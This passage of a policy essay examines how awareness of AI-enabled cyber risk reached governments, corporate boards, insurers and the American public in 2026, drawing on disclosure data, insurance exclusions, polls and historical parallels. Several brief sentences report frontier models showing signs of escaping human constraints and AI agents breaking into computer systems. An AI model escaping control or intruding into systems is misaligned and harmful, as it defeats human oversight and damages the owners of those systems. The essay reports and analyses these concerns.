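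Electoral motives do not explain the bank meeting, since Bessent and Powell held it in private and said nothing about it afterwards. Politics may explain the form of the June directive better than its date. Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, received an order, while OpenAI, whose president had given heavily to a pro-Trump committee, received a request two weeks later. The difference could also have a non-political cause, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not.

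Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump's policy changed little, and that the June order continued his usual way of governing through personal discretion instead of settled rules. The article is right about his method, but it leaves out that the administration had spent 2025 removing reasons for officials to inspect models and was inspecting them by the following summer. Mythos is the best available explanation for that change, though mainly because it reached officials such as Bessent who were willing to act on it.

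### Britain and China

British officials relied on trends more openly. AISI says it tracks the rate of progress in hacking to help governments prepare, and it passes its results to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. The Bank of England planned to question bank and insurance executives about Mythos. Britain had the best public measurements of the danger, but these responses were tests, meetings and advice, and they placed no new duty on any developer. Officials could recognise a trend early partly because acting on it at this level was easy.

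China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

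The *Qiushi* essay combines an observation about current models with a forecast, so it is no clearer than the American record on whether trends or events persuaded its author. Its publication shows what the party is willing to have its officials read, which is weaker evidence than a decision by the party's leaders. The planned legislation could become serious action, but Beijing would first have to publish a text. Both developments also fall far short of *AI 2027*, which forecast that China's leader would begin nationalising AI research by the middle of 2026.

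## How recognition reaches corporate boards

The Trump administration left much of the response to AI with the companies developing it, and the September 2026 accord relies partly on independent oversight by their boards. Boards outside the AI industry matter too, because private companies run most of America's banks, power lines and phone networks. A government warning about AI-assisted attacks achieves little unless those companies pay to repair their software.

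Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which hires the chief executive, approves strategy and checks on management. Most directors of large American companies are outsiders who meet several times a year. Nearly everything they know about the company's computers comes from executives, who may be slow to pass on bad news. Technical staff can therefore understand a danger for years before the board discusses it.

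### What makes directors act

American directors have a legal duty of oversight. A judge in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, set it out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and they must respond to the warnings they receive. To win a lawsuit, shareholders have to show that directors never made that effort or knowingly ignored warnings, not just that they used bad judgement. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The duty gives directors a strong reason to put a risk on the agenda at fixed intervals, but much less reason to check whether the reports they hear are any good.

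American public companies must also list their main risks in an annual report called a 10-K, and executives who sign a statement about a risk usually want to learn about it first. Regulators can order a company to appoint someone to manage a risk, and insurers can charge more or refuse cover. Companies routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot provide proof of insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. These pressures grow after a disaster at a similar company, when directors can easily imagine themselves in the same position.

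### Cyber risk from Target to the 2023 rules

By 2013 specialists had been warning about computer security for more than forty years. In October 2011 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had advised them to disclose serious cyber risks. Many boards still left the subject to technical staff.

Between late November and mid-December 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's security software raised alarms during the attack, but staff did not act on them. Target eventually recorded $292 million in costs, of which it expected insurance to cover about $90 million. The chief executive left the following May, although heavy losses in Canada had also weakened his position. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises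 large investors on how to vote, then recommended voting against seven of Target's ten directors. Shareholders re-elected all ten, but other boards had seen a breach put directors' seats at risk.

Because of the contractor's part in the breach, large companies could also see a small supplier's weak passwords as their own problem. Many began sending their suppliers long security questionnaires before signing contracts.

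A New York regulation that took effect in March 2017 guaranteed technical staff access to directors at banks and insurers. Each company had to appoint a chief information security officer, who had to report to the board in writing at least once a year. That September, the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, and its chief executive left the same month. In February 2018, the SEC told companies with significant cyber risks to explain the board's role in overseeing them.

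Insurers became stricter during the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, when criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment. After paying heavy claims, insurers raised prices steeply, and many turned away companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. CSIS argues that insurers' demands determined how companies handled cybersecurity in practice. That is probably too strong, because CSIS also concedes that insurers never developed a good way to verify what their customers did, and a company can complete a questionnaire without being secure.

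In October 2021, a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight suit over a breach at the hotel company Marriott, and in September 2022, another dismissed one over a breach at the software company SolarWinds. SolarWinds' shareholders complained that the full board had heard no report on cyber risk for more than two years, but the judge ruled that a poor reporting system did not amount to bad faith. The legal duty probably influenced boards mainly through lawyers' advice and the fear of lawsuits.

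On 26 July 2023 the SEC adopted binding rules that require public companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and to describe each year how their boards oversee cyber risk. A company can delay its report if the Attorney General decides that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies identify directors with cyber expertise. The rules came nearly ten years after the Target breach, when losses had already brought cyber risk to boards' attention. They mostly required all public companies to do what many large ones already did, and they kept the subject on boards' agendas.

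### AI risks in annual reports

Companies began listing AI as a risk much faster. The Conference Board, a business research group, counts the S&P 500 companies that report at least one material AI risk in their annual 10-K filings.

| Filings counted | Share reporting an AI risk |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 percent |
| 2024 | 58 percent |
| 2025, available by 15 August | 72 percent |
| 2025, data as of December | 83 percent |

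The August figure comes from The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), the December figure from its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), and the 2024 figure from CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025).

The two counts for 2025 have different cut-off dates. Companies whose financial year ends in summer or autumn had not yet filed by 15 August, and their later filings probably explain most of the increase. Eleven percentage points is about 55 companies, which is plausible if the August figure was a share of the whole index. If it was a share only of companies that had already filed, later filings cannot be the main explanation, because nearly 200 companies would have had to file after 15 August and all of them would have had to report an AI risk. The Conference Board does not explain the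 difference, so it may also have changed how it classified some risks.

The 83 percent figure appeared on 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But its data end in December 2025, so it cannot reflect any reaction to that model.

Companies mostly name commercial risks. In the August count, 38 percent cited damage to their reputation, for instance from a chatbot's mistakes or a failed AI project, and 20 percent cited cybersecurity. The cybersecurity share was unchanged from 2024, although the share reporting any AI risk rose by 14 points over the same period. Only 40 companies warned that AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous.

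Companies have reasons to list AI as a risk that have little to do with alarm. American law gives them some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. A company that promises investors large gains from AI therefore has reason to warn that AI might disappoint. Lawyers also borrow wording from other companies' filings, so a warning can spread without any board having discussed it. The Conference Board's definition of AI also includes robotics and automation, as CFO Brew notes. The jump from 12 to 83 percent is therefore weak evidence about what directors think, though it is good evidence that corporate lawyers noticed AI.

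Large European companies most often describe AI as multiplying cyber threats, while American companies stress reputation, according to the Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), a study of S&P Europe 350 companies. Some of the European companies warned that an attack could stop production or deliveries as well as computers. The Conference Board attributes much of Europe's rise in disclosure to legislation, including the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and rules on cyber resilience in finance that have applied since January 2025. That is plausible, but its survey of chief executives offers little support, since 25.3 percent in Europe named changing AI regulation as a risk, compared with 24.9 percent in North America.

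### Directors' skills and responsibility for AI

Boards have recruited few AI experts. According to The Conference Board, disclosed AI expertise in the S&P 500 rose from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025, while cyber expertise rose from 15 to 27 percent. The Conference Board describes these figures as shares of directors in one place and shares of companies in another. If they are shares of companies, only about 14 boards in the index had a director with disclosed AI expertise in 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because some directors may understand AI even though their biographies don't mention it.

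In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September, 71 percent of about 600 directors of American public companies said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee the company well. Yet only 27 percent rated specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in a new director, compared with 81 percent for fitting in with the board's culture.

PwC also asked directors to choose up to three AI risks that concerned them most. "Cybersecurity, data privacy, or intellectual property risks" came first with 69 percent, ahead of large investments without clear returns with 44 percent. The first result suggests that many directors connect AI with security of some kind, but PwC combined three different worries in one answer, so a director who fears that staff will paste trade secrets into a chatbot would choose the same answer as one who fears an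 AI-assisted attack on a power station.

Boards look better prepared in a smaller survey by the advisory firm BDO. Of the more than 200 directors it questioned in June 2026, 80 percent said their board had a clear framework for overseeing AI adoption and cyber risk (Geller, 2026, *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*). Directors can have a framework and still lack the skills to use it, and having one helps them meet their *Caremark* duty.

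Company documents give a much lower figure. ISS reviewed the statements that more than 3,000 American companies sent to shareholders before annual votes and found that only 245, about 8 percent, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI (Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*). Some boards may oversee AI without disclosing it, but directors answering a survey also have an obvious reason to describe their work favorably.

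Responsibility is often unclear below the board as well. The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 514 chief information security officers about AI. Between 15 and 19 percent, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for how their company governs AI (Hinton 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*). Among companies with at least $10 billion in revenue, 65 percent had put someone in charge of AI security, usually alongside another job, but only 21 percent had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI. Just 73 respondents came from companies of that size, so the 21 percent represents about 15 people. The questions were new in 2026, so the answers cannot show whether anything changed after April.

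PwC, BDO and IANS sell advice or research to companies, and Artico recruits security chiefs, so all four may benefit when boards feel unprepared. That is a reason to be somewhat wary of PwC's 71 percent figure, but not of BDO's 80 percent, which runs against BDO's commercial interest.

The survey questions are about harm to the company, which is a bigger problem for anyone using them to measure recognition of a national-security threat. Directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. If an attack costs a water company $10 million and leaves a city without drinking water for a week, the directors have to answer to shareholders for the $10 million and for whatever the city can recover in court. The rest of the damage is the kind of externality that Ding and Dafoe describe, and directors could take AI very seriously while giving that damage little thought.

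### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have acted more visibly than boards, but mostly in response to lawsuits. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose standard wording appears in most American business policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A general liability policy with the broadest exclusion doesn't cover injuries, property damage or claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by late April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests, according to CSIS.

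The insurer Berkley wrote a far wider exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It could affect directors and executives personally, because they usually rely on insurance bought by the company to pay their legal costs when shareholders sue. An executive who overstated the company's AI abilities and was sued for it would have no cover under Berkley's wording, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), a summary of a RAND study of the market.

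Verisk described its exclusions publicly in October 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported Berkley's that November, so neither company was reacting to Mythos. CSIS attributes the exclusions to lawsuits and the difficulty of setting a price for coverage. By one count, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. RAND found that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. None of this has much to do with hacking, but insurers also fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, which is closer to a security concern.

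CSIS's description of insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States seems premature, because insurers with permission to exclude AI might not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies. RAND found that most insurers had taken no position, leaving policies that neither cover nor exclude AI by name. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the worries to prove exaggerated and predict that insurers will develop specific AI cover, as they did for cyber risk. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

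There are early signs of such cover. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines, and underwriters at Beazley now ask companies how they govern AI before agreeing to insure them. CSIS reports that the boards of the firms that run the Lloyd's of London insurance market rank AI second only to geopolitical risk. This is the best evidence that any group of boards has made AI a priority, though assessing risk is these firms' business, so they may be far ahead of other companies.

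Cyber insurance is a better test of how insurers see AI-assisted attacks, because it covers losses from hacking. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned in 2026 that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold, but cyber insurance prices were still falling in October (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). Competition also pushes prices down, so the fall doesn't prove that insurers think Dimon is wrong. But insurers raised prices quickly once ransomware claims arrived, and this time they seem to be waiting for claims rather than acting on warnings.

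### Alliances and budgets after April 2026

Large companies have responded most clearly to AI as a national-security matter through an alliance that already existed. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy helped launch the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Geller (2026) explains in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that some operators of essential services were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them.

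By August, Dimon was trying to unite corporate America around a common approach to AI risk, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026). On 29 September, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it had grown to nearly fifty companies in six sectors, with Dimon as chair and chief executives as members. These members included all five bank chiefs whom the Treasury had called in over Mythos. The alliance's first listed aim is to understand "cyber risk created by LLMs" (large language models) and fix the flaws the models expose. In the announcement, the alliance also promises to "strengthen national security", a phrase that hardly ever appears in the surveys of directors.

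The timing suggests that Mythos gave the alliance more members and a more specific purpose, but did not create it. Its aims do not commit members to a particular sum or deadline. One aim is to promote the secure adoption of language models, which suits members that sell them, such as Microsoft and Google. Chief executives can join an alliance without a board vote, although many of them sit on their own boards and some, like Dimon, chair them.

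Evidence about budgets is thinner, partly because companies rarely publish what they spend on security. JPMorganChase's *200 days into the frontier* (2026), which the bank's technology leaders published on 2 November, tells chief executives to reconsider how much risk they accept and to "fund the necessary change". It warns that outdated software can become a liability overnight. This is advice to other companies, not a record of the bank's own spending. That month Dimon also linked the use of frontier AI in cyber defence to higher costs, comparing it to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*. His complaint suggests that the bank is paying more, but it does not show how much more or whether smaller companies are too.

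### Specialists, officials and attacks as teachers

Boards seem to have learned about AI as a commercial risk mainly from their own companies' use of it and from lawsuits. Most of the rise in disclosure came between 2023 and 2025, before American officials had said much to ordinary companies about AI-assisted attacks. In Europe, legislators probably had more influence.

A much smaller group of companies learned of AI as a security threat by a different route, through Mythos Preview and the Treasury's warning to a few banks. JPMorgan could also learn from its own staff, who had access to the model. Its technology leaders wrote of being "more than 200 days" into a new era, counting from about the week of the Mythos announcement. Specialists and government both played a part, but they had a working model to point to, and the alliance's aims do not mention any scaling trend.

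Boards learned more about hacking from attacks than from specialists or officials, but so far they have learned less about AI from attacks. The fall in cyber insurance prices suggests that AI-assisted attacks have not yet caused losses large enough to alarm insurers. If one does, the public should learn of it within days of the company deciding that it is material, because the SEC's 2023 rules require disclosure. But the company does not have to say whether the attackers used AI, and often it will not know. Directors at other companies could therefore read about the AI equivalent of the Target breach without realizing that AI was involved.

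## How recognition reaches the public

Directors hear about AI from executives, lawyers and insurers. Most other people hear about it from the news, politicians and each other, and have less reason to keep following it. Social scientists have described four mechanisms by which a danger known to specialists gains or loses public attention. These mechanisms lead to different expectations about AI, and researchers can partly distinguish them using polls.

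### Four mechanisms of public attention

In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, then compared their answers with the amount of news coverage each issue received. The voters' ranking matched the ranking by coverage almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw's 1972 paper used the term agenda-setting for the idea that news influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions. The correlation couldn't show whether coverage came before public concern or after it, but Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder later tested the idea with edited television newscasts. After several days of newscasts with added stories about weak American defences, viewers moved defence from sixth to second in their ranking of eight national problems. If this mechanism dominates, the public should rank AI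 higher during months of heavy coverage and lower again afterwards.

John Zaller, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that most people adopt the positions of politicians they trust on distant issues instead of working out their own. In his account, public opinion moves in one direction when leaders of both parties agree and splits along party lines when they disagree. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, so Zaller's account predicts a growing gap between the parties.

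Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) proposed the social amplification of risk to explain why some small risks cause uproar while some large ones cause none. In their account, news of a danger passes through scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and neighbours, who can each amplify it by adding vivid detail or mute it by leaving things out. The reaction then has its own effects, such as lawsuits, boycotts or new rules, which may cost far more than the original harm. On this account, concern depends much more on how easily people can picture a danger and pass it on than on how many people it could kill. The theory is hard to test because almost any level of concern can count as amplified or muted after the fact.

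The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. At first specialists know about a problem and the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event makes people alarmed about the problem and confident that the country can fix it. Their interest declines as they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would pay. After that the issue gets little attention apart from brief revivals, though agencies created during the alarm often survive. Downs thought the cycle applied best to problems that hurt a minority and whose causes benefit many others. AI-assisted crime fits that description fairly well.

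### Fallout after Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The men fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. A Japanese newspaper broke the story two weeks after the test. Shoppers in Japan stopped buying tuna, and by August 1955 campaigners there had collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons.

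Weapons scientists had known about fallout since 1945, but it took an accident to make it a public issue. Even then, the Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955 to publish an account of how far fallout could spread. In a Gallup poll that spring, only 17 percent of Americans could say what the word meant. Two years later, about half thought fallout was a real danger.

Specialists did much to bring the dangers of nuclear testing to public attention. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. From 1958, researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive element that fallout had carried into cows' milk. Parents could worry about radioactive teeth without understanding the physics, which is an example of what Kasperson calls amplification.

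In August 1963, more than nine years after Bravo, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Public attention then collapsed, although the arsenals kept growing. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964, and it soon vanished from the surveys. People lost interest because this partial solution moved the tests underground, where nobody could see them or find traces of them in milk, and not because of the cost, as in Downs's account.

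### Climate change after June 1988

Climate scientists had something close to a scaling curve. Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had shown carbon dioxide rising smoothly since 1958. James Hansen, who led a NASA climate institute, told Congress about the resulting warming in 1986 and 1987, but few people noticed.

On 23 June 1988, Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the warming trend was not natural variation. The evidence had hardly changed since his previous appearance, but this time he spoke during a severe drought, on a day when Washington reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. In a 2007 review of polls, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers report that the share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39 percent in 1986 to 58 percent in September 1988.

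The costs became clearer in the 1990s, when diplomats negotiated limits on emissions. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Public opinion then split by party. In the late 1990s just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and votes explained changes in public concern much better than new scientific information did.

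Hansen's testimony therefore made people aware of climate change without making it a priority.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters ask the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research site Our World in Data, compares five surveys that all recruited people at random. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

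Wording still makes a large difference to poll results. In March 2026, 55 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The comparable figure in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is 39 percent, but Gallup also offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose.

The most direct questions about national security come from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 20 years is a long time and an "attack" could mean anything from faked videos to a blackout.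 Foreign spies already use software in most of their work, so a person could easily answer yes without being alarmed.

The same respondents split over whether AI would make national-security risks better (37 percent) or worse (41 percent). The two results are compatible, since someone may expect AI-assisted attacks and also expect AI to help stop them. Younger adults, women, Democrats and people who don't use AI were more likely to expect AI to worsen the risks.

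Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The national-security practitioners surveyed earlier that year also ranked misuse first.

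Two other polls that month gave similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that most want to slow development but not stop it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll which found that most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The headline overstates the result, because people can accept these warnings without being terrified.

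Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results of a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll in which Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
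|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, US adults | How likely is it that foreign governments will use AI to attack the US within 20 years? | Very likely 43 percent, somewhat likely 44 percent |
| Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup) | 4–11 May 2026, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | 39, 9 and 52 percent |
| Pew (Roser) | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI, or equally both? | 52, 9 and 37 percent |
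| Economist/YouGov (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": Democrats 53 percent, independents 45, Republicans 29 |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64, 8 and about 27 percent |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38 percent, somewhat 35 percent |

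Every question in the table mentions AI, and Quinnipiac's also mentions the threat. Someone who had not thought about extinction all year could sincerely choose "somewhat concerned" and soon forget about it.

### Worry without priority

Few people choose AI when pollsters ask them to rank it against other problems. For its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list that included AI. One percent chose AI. Four percent put it first or second, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living and 8 percent for national security. In the same survey, 43 percent said AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity.

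A list reminds people of issues they might otherwise forget, so open questions are a harder test of recognition. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29 percent, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4 percent.

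Both surveys came before most of the news about agents breaking into computer systems, and before company leaders called for a slowdown in September. But YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) shows that people still ranked inflation first in early October, days after Quinnipiac published its figures on human survival. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the leading priorities when Gallup asked about the midterms. The war may have hurt AI's ranking in particular, because voters who care about national security had a real conflict to think about.

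*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls on 3 November were also most concerned with economics. The best evidence that AI influenced votes concerns data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, both nationally and in every close Senate race. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed the data centres and still voted Republican. The CBS question named data centres, and voters can call an issue a major factor when a pollster names it even if they voted on something else, such as the price of food.

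Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast in *AI 2027* that 20 percent of Americans would name AI as the most important problem by October 2027. The share was 1 percent in June 2026, so it would have to grow twentyfold in 16 months. Public concern can grow that fast, as it did with Covid, but it took a disease that closed people's schools and workplaces.

Politicians appear to know that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which issues would matter most to voters. Six percent put AI or data centres in the top three, while 93 percent put inflation and the cost of living in the top three. Members of Congress who ignore AI annoy many people only slightly, so ignoring it is an easy choice until voters punish someone for it.

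### Jobs, privacy and electricity

Most of the worries people connect with their own lives are not about security. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April 2026 about whether AI helps or hurts various things.

| | Hurts | Helps |
|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63 percent | 13 percent |
| US job creation | 56 percent | 21 percent |
| The national economy | 42 percent | 27 percent |
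| US competitiveness with other countries | 32 percent | 38 percent |

Competitiveness, the item closest to rivalry with China, was the only one on which more voters thought AI helped. The poll took place less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when bankers and officials were discussing the model intensely.

The AP-NORC results show a similar order of priorities. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could call everything important, so the low score for China is more informative than the high scores for control and jobs. Trump's officials have mostly ranked these aims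 in the opposite order.

People fear for jobs in general much more than for their own. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years. Only 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). That is still many more people than have reason to expect a foreign government to attack them personally.

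Data centres provoke the strongest reactions. In May, Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent oppose it strongly. Voters in the Echelon survey disliked the idea of a data centre even more than that of a nuclear power plant.

| Proposed building in the voter's community | Oppose | Support |
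|---|---|---|
| Data centre to power AI | 62 percent | 27 percent |
| Nuclear power plant | 57 percent | 34 percent |
| Data centre for searches and video streaming | 53 percent | 35 percent |
| Chip factory | 35 percent | 49 percent |

Mentioning AI raises opposition to much the same building by nine points, so most of the opposition is to data centres themselves. In the same survey, 78 percent thought data centres strain the local power grid and 74 percent thought they use too much water.

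Kasperson's account fits this pattern well. A data centre has an address and a planning hearing, and its neighbours can talk to each other about it. The weaknesses that AI models found in internet encryption are probably more serious for the country, but people have almost nothing to tell each other about them because the companies haven't named any algorithms or victims.

Opposition to data centres could still slow AI development, so voters may affect national security without thinking about it. Politicians who respond to them will have reason to discuss electricity bills and water, but little reason to discuss the theft of model weights.

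### Opinion before and after April 2026

If demonstrations and incidents persuade the public, answers to the same poll questions should have changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Several pollsters have repeated their questions.

| Statement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55 percent, March 2026 | 53 percent, September 2026 | −2 |
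| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50 percent, June 2025 | 52 percent, June 2026 | +2 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31 percent, 2025 | 39 percent, May 2026 | +8 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 73 percent, 2025 | 79 percent, May 2026 | +6 |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad) | 20 percent, 2025 | 27 percent, 2026 | +7 |

Quinnipiac's comparison is the most useful because its two polls were only six months apart, one before and one after Mythos, the summer's agent incidents and the September warnings. The two-point fall is within the usual sampling error, so the polls show no clear change in opinion.

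Only the last four weeks of the year covered by Gallup's eight-point rise came after the Mythos announcement, so the rise is weaker evidence that events matter than it first appears. It also only returned the figure to about its 2023 level of 40 percent. The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 percent, and the share of that group expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points. Job prospects gave young people looking for their first job a better reason to turn against AI than a hacking demonstration did.

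A rougher comparison also suggests stability. In March, 57 percent of 6,594 people surveyed by Blue Rose Research (2026) in online panels said the pace of AI was too fast, and AP-NORC's figure in September was 64 percent. The apparent rise probably comes from the form of the question, because 15 percent of Blue Rose's respondents were unsure, while AP-NORC had almost no unsure answers. Among Blue Rose respondents who gave an opinion, 67 percent said too fast.

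Other polls suggest that fear did grow in September. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on the 22nd, and YouGov's report on that week's poll described concerns as rising quickly. These findings can be consistent with Quinnipiac's, because a story about agents that escape control may make the risks of AI seem more serious without changing what anyone expects from AI at home or at work. Quinnipiac's question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of a catastrophe, and its question about human survival has no published result from before April for comparison.

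The average can also hide a change in one part of the public. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Pew's data show a smaller gap between the parties. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, but by June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were.

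This is what Zaller would expect once a Republican president had argued against slowing AI down. It is only partial confirmation, because conservatives' concern held steady rather than falling. Trump's reassurance may have cancelled out the effect of the news, or neither may have influenced them much. More than half of Republicans also told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, despite the president's view. Neither party owns the issue yet. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest share for any of the 12 issues listed. Climate change was in a similar position in the late 1990s, so the present gap between the parties may widen.

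### Experiments with warnings and security framing

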